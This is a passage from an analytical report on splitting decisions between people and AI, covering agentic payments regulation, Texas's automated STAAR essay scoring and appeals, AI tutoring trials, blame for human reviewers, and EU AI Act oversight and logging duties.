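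In November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) identifies the regulator's main concern as agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments quickly and on a large scale. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for following the rules, even if another company supplied the AI. They must understand how much autonomy an agent has and be able to control its risks in real time.

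A bank must also prepare for customers who send their own AI agents. It needs to know when it is dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed the agent to do. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments from agents at all.

Existing law fits these payments poorly. British rules require a customer's explicit consent to start a payment, and Payment Expert (2026) points out that they were not written for autonomous systems. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA announced plans in October 2026 for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The Mills Review calls for consumers to be able to give agents clearly limited authority and to withdraw it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

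Trading firms already control their algorithms in a similar way, and Knight's failure suggests how to set the limits. Suppose a customer lets an agent pay bills of up to £100 each. If a fault makes it pay the same £100 bill 50 times, it pays out £5,000 without any payment breaking the limit. A second limit of £300 a month across all bills would stop the payments at £300. Withdrawing the agent's authority, like using a trading firm's kill function, stops further payments but doesn't recover money already sent.

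Limits for each customer also can't prevent trouble that many agents cause together. If thousands of agents reacted to the same rumour about a bank by moving their owners' savings on the same morning, the bank could run short of cash even if every transfer was within its limit. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called on financial institutions in June 2026 to build safeguards against AI-related risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

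## In education, what is lost when marking or tutoring is automated?

A teacher who sets 20 equations already has the answers. She wants her students to get better at solving equations, whereas a customer who lets an AI agent pay a bill only wants it paid. Students improve partly by struggling with the problems, so a division of work that produces more correct answers can leave them knowing less. They may never acquire a skill if they hand over their practice to AI, while an experienced professional who relies on AI may lose some of a skill already learned.

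The most important score is the one the student gets on a later test without the AI, so it isn't enough to compare the accuracy of the student, the AI and the two together.

Marking is the teacher's job, and teachers learn from doing it. A teacher who reads 30 essays and finds that 12 students misunderstood the same passage can go over it again the next day. If software marks the essays and gives her only the scores, she knows that 12 students did badly but not why.

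### How Texas marks its essays

Teachers don't mark their own students' answers on Texas's state test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), so the dispute there is mostly about accuracy. From 2023, state law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points. According to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, which the state had to score and report within 21 days. The state estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million, or roughly $1 an answer.

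Texas began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The engine was trained on answers that people had already scored, and it predicts the score a person would give from features such as spelling, sentence variety and meaning. It is not a chatbot, and it doesn't keep learning as it scores new answers.

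This is selective automation on a very large scale. The engine scores every answer written for the English-language tests, and some answers then go to a person, whose score is final. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests. The table shows why people scored answers on the spring 2024 reading tests, using figures from the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

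| Reason a person scored the answer | Number of answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 0.93 million | 10% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 1.59 million | 16% |
| The answer or its score was unusual | 0.22 million | 2% |
| Total | 2.74 million | 28% |

The people scoring these answers don't see the engine's score, so the random check is a fair test of how often they agree with it. The engine did worse on answers where its confidence was low, which suggests that the answers sent to people are the ones that need human scoring.

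To pass the state's test, the engine must agree with human scorers almost as often as they agree with each other. The gap can be no more than about five percentage points, so if two people give the same score to 70% of answers, the engine must match them on at least about 65%. Its average score must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of theirs. In 2024, the engine met all the criteria on every question.

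The engine also gives some zeros that nobody reviews. In spring 2024, six of its nine flags led straight to a zero, for answers that were blank, refused the question, were mostly in Spanish, were too short, repeated the same text or copied the test's own wording. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a different process, in which answers that the engine flags as blank, too short or otherwise odd go to people.

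About 16% of third-grade essays got one of these automatic zeros, mostly for copying or for having eight words or fewer. Most of those essays probably deserved a zero, but a child whose essay didn't would need an adult to ask for a second look.

### What the appeals show

A parent or school district can question a score, but only the district's testing staff can submit the request. A person then rescores the answer. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the score can't go down and that the state charges $50 if it doesn't go up.

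Requests to rescore Texas's STAAR reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21% of those it reviewed. The changes affected less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026).

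The 21% figure covers answers that districts chose because they expected a higher score, and the 0.5% figure is based on treating every unquestioned answer as if it was scored correctly, so neither is the engine's error rate.

Some scores would rise on a second reading even if the engine were perfectly fair. If two careful scorers disagree on 40% of essays, and each is equally likely to be the more generous, a second reading would give 20% of essays a higher score and another 20% a lower one, but Texas ignores the lower scores.

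Of the scores that rose, 42% had originally been given by people, who score only about a quarter of answers. If districts questioned both kinds of score equally often, a person's score was about twice as likely to rise as the engine's. People get many of the answers that are hardest to score, so this doesn't mean that they are worse at scoring.

The third-grade results are harder to explain. In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Ordinary disagreement between scorers would rarely produce such large changes. Automatic zeros might be part of the reason, since third graders got the most of them in 2024. The state could show whether they were by publishing how many of the raised scores began as automatic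 zeros.

School districts also challenged the scoring in court, worried by how many students received zeros. Dallas's superintendent put the share at 45% to 50%, depending on the grade, according to NBC DFW. In July 2025 the appeals court dismissed the case because the districts had no expert evidence that the scoring was unreliable. The state's experts defended the scoring engine, and one of them, Harvard professor Andrew Ho, blamed a real decline in achievement.

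The court also reasoned that a rescore shows only that a person and the engine disagreed, not which was right. This is a sound point about the engine's accuracy, but it is less helpful to a student because, under the state's rules, the person's score is the one that counts.

At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students who had failed English turned out to have passed. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. The principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves, but the district took that risk for them. At $50 each, the 65% of the district's 5,420 requests that didn't succeed would have cost about $176,000, which a smaller or poorer district might not be willing to spend.

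### Checks that nobody has to request

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had a person rescore the essay of any student who is one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency. This directs people's time to cases where a small error would change the result, however confident the engine was. It also helps students whose parents don't know they can appeal. But it misses students who needed two more points and those who passed because their score was too high.

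Texas will replace STAAR with a new test in the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that automatic rescoring will continue and that the end-of-year reading test will have only one essay. The new tests would keep the same mix of automated and human scoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*.

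The state's own reviews can correct more mistakes than appeals do. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students got extra credit in September 2026 after experts reviewed short typed answers. The experts might accept "ferst" for "first", for example. The review helped about twice as many students as the year's appeals did, and no school had to ask for it. The scoring engine hadn't graded any of these answers, so the episode isn't evidence against it.

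### England's withdrawn grades

A second marker can check a grade only if there is student work to read. England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so there were no exam scripts. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had teachers predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A formula then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, based largely on its results in the previous three years, and assigned the grades to students in rank order.

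If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in chemistry in those years, this year's best chemistry student would probably not get it either, however good she was. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' predicted grades, which tended to help private schools.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of the grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. After protests, the government dropped the formula on 17 August and let students have their teacher's grade if it was higher. By then some university courses were already full. The teachers' grades were generous, so the share of A-levels with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths.

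The formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual wanted. It could do that and still give thousands of students the wrong grade, and they had no exam paper to prove it. An average score can likewise be right while individual scores are wrong, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Texas's test of the engine's average.

### An AI that advises the tutor

When AI helps with teaching, students may put in less effort of their own. Having them deal only with a person might be the safest arrangement. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested this arrangement in a randomized trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American school students. During an online session, the tutor could ask an AI what to say next, then use, change or ignore its suggestion.

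Students whose tutors had access to the AI were four percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. The gain was up to nine points for students of lower-rated tutors, who presumably had more to learn from the suggestions. These figures include any tutors who had access but rarely used it, so the effect of using the AI may be larger.

Tutors who had the AI also used more of the strategies that help students understand. Some of the AI's suggestions used language unsuited to the student's age, but a tutor could notice this and rephrase them.

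### An AI that writes and a tutor who approves

A UK trial on the mathematics platform Eedi gave the AI more of the work. When a student asked for help, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. When LearnLM was assigned, it drafted each message, and one of 17 human tutors could rewrite it before the student saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most two characters changed.

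Students who had LearnLM's help later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only a human tutor. This is the right kind of measure because it tests what students could do afterwards. But the trial had only 165 students, so the 5.5-point difference could easily be larger or smaller in another school.

The high approval rate may mean that the drafts were good, which would be encouraging, or that the tutors had stopped reading carefully. Planting errors in some drafts, as suggested for the accounts clerk, would help to show which, provided the software blocked any errors the tutors missed before they reached a student. The trial also can't show how LearnLM would do without the tutors, because they rewrote nearly a quarter of its drafts.

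### Students who use AI alone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI help without a human tutor. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey did mathematics practice in three groups. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of answers. The third had no AI. All the students later took an exam without AI.

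| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If students who practised without AI averaged 50 marks in the exam, those who practised with GPT Base would average about 41. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think the GPT Base students were doing better. GPT Tutor largely prevented the drop in exam marks, but its students did no better in the exam than those without AI, despite scoring much higher during practice.

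The researchers suggest that students used GPT Base as a crutch. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that the AI sessions covered only about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when students use AI for most of their homework.

The three designs can't be reliably ranked by these numbers, because the British trial compared AI with a human tutor, while the Turkish one compared it with practising without AI. The trials also used different tests, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. A better model would probably explain mathematics more accurately, but it would also be better at doing students' homework for them.

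The designs differ more clearly in who can catch a mistake:

| Design | What a teacher or tutor can notice | Who can correct a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises a tutor | A bad suggestion, and whether the student follows the explanation | The tutor, before the student hears it |
| AI drafts and a tutor approves | A bad draft, if she reads it carefully, and the student's replies | The tutor, before sending it or in the next message |
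| Student uses AI alone | Only the finished work, unless someone reads the chat | The student, if she spots it; otherwise the teacher, if it shows up in later work |

A student will find it hard to check an explanation of something she doesn't yet understand, whereas an accounts clerk who approves a payment at least knows what a correct invoice looks like.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem isn't confined to one Turkish school. FutureEd describes a June working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, on "cognitive surrender", in which students let AI do the thinking for them. The paper is about mathematics, but Rismanchian, one of its researchers, worries that the same thing may be happening in writing and science. The paper doesn't establish how common this is or how much learning is lost.

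Teachers can check whether students did their own homework by giving a ten-minute quiz without AI. If a student gets 90% on the homework and 40% on the quiz, she probably didn't do the homework on her own. The quiz also shows where each student goes wrong, which restores some of what teachers lose when they no longer watch students work.

Hamsa Bastani, a researcher on the Turkish experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on these tools too early may never build the skills they need to use them well.

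## Who answers when a divided decision goes wrong?

A tutor who approves an AI's bad explanation can correct it in the next message, but when a decision does lasting harm, someone may have to explain it, accept punishment or pay compensation. People disagree about whether approving work done mostly by software makes a person responsible for the result or only gives everyone else someone to blame.

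People, unlike algorithms, can bear responsibility, but this is a much weaker reason to have a person decide if whoever signs has no real chance of stopping a mistake.

### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the people behind it.

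One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident far worse. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Newspapers mainly blamed human error, as did a presidential commission in the opening pages of its report, although the commission also found systemic problems.

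In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning made his mistake harder to correct. It stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and it came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had already recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

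Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 worked, so only the crew could have failed. American aviation law similarly makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's. Her cases show how people can blame the wrong person, but not how often they do, and she writes about public blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known about the software fault, and investigators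 had months to find it before the story became public.

The driving cases differ on who was held responsible. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the backup driver and not Uber, but the Miami jury in the Autopilot case assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

### Rules that require oversight nobody can provide

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person have discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He thinks all three approaches depend on people doing something the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

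An organization can easily comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person approve whatever the system recommends. Letting people override the system helps only if they do so in the right cases, and Green cites studies in which they mostly didn't. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In some experiments, explanations meant to make oversight meaningful led people to trust wrong answers more.

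Green also objects that these rules make bad systems look safe. Officials can praise an algorithm as more accurate than people and then, when someone criticizes it, point to the person who checks it. Austria's employment service advertised its algorithm's objectivity and precision but also called it a mere "second opinion".

In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

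Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it should have to publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight the agency relies on works. The public would then review the report, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval. Some uses would be banned altogether, because even a perfect reviewer can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust.

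The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the system, which seems right. But it would be slow, and an agency would need evidence to introduce an algorithm but none to keep relying on unaided officials, who may be making more mistakes. A company has no equivalent of democratic approval, though a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

### What a reviewer needs in order to make a difference

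Defenders of human sign-off can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns reviewers working in poor conditions. They argue that the outcome changes when a named person has enough time, the right information and the power to refuse. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined court cases that a defendant can lose by not responding. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. But unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked, so the study is better evidence that the AI helped the reviewers than that the reviewers improved on the AI.

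The information a reviewer sees clearly affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts in cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's judgement was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's answers instead. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong, which is where a reviewer matters most.

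The evidence is mixed on whether telling people they are accountable makes them more careful. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets with aids that were unreliable to different degrees. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots in airline-style cockpits and found no significant effect from imposing accountability on them. The pilots' own sense of accountability did seem to matter, but a manager can't create that just by requiring a signature.

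Working conditions can also keep reviewers from using their formal powers. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that systems penalize the person who overrides them. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that good oversight depends on colleagues and developers the reviewer can consult, and that people may stop asking each other once an AI gives them a confident answer.

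None of these studies tests time, information and authority together, so the reply to Green is plausible. An employer that relies on it should still test its own reviewers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is Europe's main attempt to make human oversight work. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring, and divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The table summarizes the European Commission's *Article 14*.

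| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them in where feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
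| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly |
| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to stop the system safely, for example with a stop button |
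| 14(5) | For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |

Clause 14(4)(b) looks weak because knowing about automation bias doesn't eliminate it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the deployer, not the provider, controls many of the bias's causes, such as motivation and how an organization runs its work.

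The deployer has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. The list of what overseers need doesn't mention time. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", but a deployer could also claim to comply by assigning a trained, authorized reviewer who has 20 seconds per case.

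Whether such a deployer complies depends on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the system has a stop button and a trained reviewer, but an experiment would show whether the reviewer catches errors, which is much closer to the proof Green wants.

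The two-person rule in Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9%. If they both mistake the same close resemblance for a match, or one copies the other, both could confirm nearly 30%, so it matters that they check separately.

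The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a European police force in Detroit's position might not need a second reviewer. Article 26 does forbid police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match made after the event, but one careless reviewer might be enough to meet that requirement.

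### When the duties apply

None of these oversight duties is in force yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
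| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore avoid Article 14 for years by keeping an old system largely unchanged. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope, but the Commission must write matching safety rules for it that apply by 2 August 2028.

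### Twenty seconds per referral

The Act provides for fines, but Article 14 doesn't settle who compensates a person harmed by a badly supervised system.

A hospital uses software to sort family doctors' letters into urgent and routine referrals. The software writes a one-line summary of each letter and recommends a category, which a nurse approves or changes. She has two hours for 360 letters, or 20 seconds each. One letter mentions on its second page that the patient is bleeding and losing weight. The summary leaves this out, the software recommends "routine", and the nurse approves it. The patient waits five months for his appointment, and by then his cancer has spread.

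*Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the "many hands problem", because several parties may each bear some responsibility for the same harm. The law could hold any of three of them liable:

| Who is liable | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person who approves | She has a strong reason to check | She may lack the time or information to check properly |
| The organization that chose the division | It controls the staffing, the targets and the choice of software | It may not be able to find faults inside the software |
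| The maker | It can fix a fault for every customer at once | It can't control how much time customers give their reviewers |

**The nurse** could have opened the letter, but if reading a letter takes two minutes, she would get through only 60 in her session and leave 300 patients waiting. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't give her more time. She might protect herself by marking nearly everything urgent, which would make the sorting useless. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds a related problem in a mathematical model, where making doctors liable for relying on AI can lead them to use it less for the disadvantaged patients the rule is meant to protect.

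In many countries the hospital would pay for the nurse's negligence anyway, so holding her responsible would mostly mean disciplining her, as happened to the Detroit detective, or taking away her license.

**The hospital** chose to give the nurse 20 seconds per letter, and it could have chosen differently. Reading every letter would take 12 hours instead of two, adding £250 per session at £25 an hour. Suppose that over ten sessions the software marks nine urgent letters as routine, and the nurse catches three of them at 20 seconds each but would catch eight if she read everything. The hospital would be paying £2,500 to catch five more errors, or £500 each, which is very little compared with the harm from a late cancer diagnosis.

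**The maker** could change the software to display any sentence that mentions a warning symptom. If the change cost £50,000 and 100 hospitals used the software, that would be a one-off £500 per hospital. This might be the cheapest remedy, but the maker has less reason to pay for it if the nurse's signature shields it from liability. *Explainability matters* (2025) notes that a human user in control reduces the scope of the maker's liability, while more automation expands it. A maker may therefore prefer to keep a reviewer in the process even if it knows she can't do much. The Court of Justice stopped SCHUFA from avoiding responsibility in a similar way when it ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision, even though a lender acts last.

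In this case, the hospital should probably compensate the patient and then recover a share from the software's maker if the summary was defective. The patient can easily identify the hospital but may never learn who made the software. British law has a similar rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays first. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that other policymakers also define in advance who is responsible. If no nurse had reviewed the letter, the hospital and the maker would still have to divide the cost, as with software that diagnoses eye disease on its own.

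The blame would shift if the facts were different. If the nurse had two minutes and the full letter on her screen but approved it after three seconds, she would deserve much of the blame. The maker should bear more of it if it had told the hospital that a 20-second check of the summary was safe. It should bear less if it had warned the hospital to read every letter, unless it had also sold the software by promising that nobody would need to.

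### Records that make an answer possible

Nobody can tell these versions of the case apart without good records. A signature proves only that the nurse approved the referral. An investigator would need to know much more:

| Record | What it might show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| What she saw | The summary left out the bleeding, and the letter was behind a link she didn't open | Whether she had time to open it |
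| How long she took | 18 seconds, against a target of 20 | Whether she was concentrating |
| How often she disagreed | She changed 2 of her last 3,600 recommendations | Whether those changes were right |
| Who set the target, and why | A manager chose 20 seconds without testing it | Whether more time would have caught this error |

Disagreement is the easiest of these to misread. A reviewer who rarely disagrees may have little to correct, as with the nurse or a loan officer who has an accurate credit score, but some guidance treats such a reviewer as a rubber stamp. In this example the software makes about 0.9 serious errors per session, so even a perfect nurse would find nothing to correct in about 40% of sessions. Over ten sessions, though, she would expect to find about nine errors, so if the nurse made only two changes, that would be a reason to test her with planted errors.

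The last row of the table matters as much as the others. If the hospital records the nurse's every click but not its own choices, she will be easier to blame. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends recording who justifies the use of a system, who can scrutinize it and what triggers action. It also points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewer.

European law will require only some of this. The European Commission's *Article 12* obliges high-risk systems to log events automatically, but only the logs for remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified a result, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't record how people delegated the work and oversaw it. For example, the company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) built a logging system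 that recorded which customer organization had used its AI but not which person. Filling the gap also takes more than an organization chart. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises deployers to name the reviewer and document her authority and what should make her intervene.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to people who don't need them. It recommends restricting access and extracting only what a dispute requires. The hospital could store the nurse's timings under her name but let managers see only team averages unless someone files a complaint.

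The hospital also has to keep the records long enough. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The patient in this case waited five months just to see a specialist. If he complained two months later, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of what the nurse saw.
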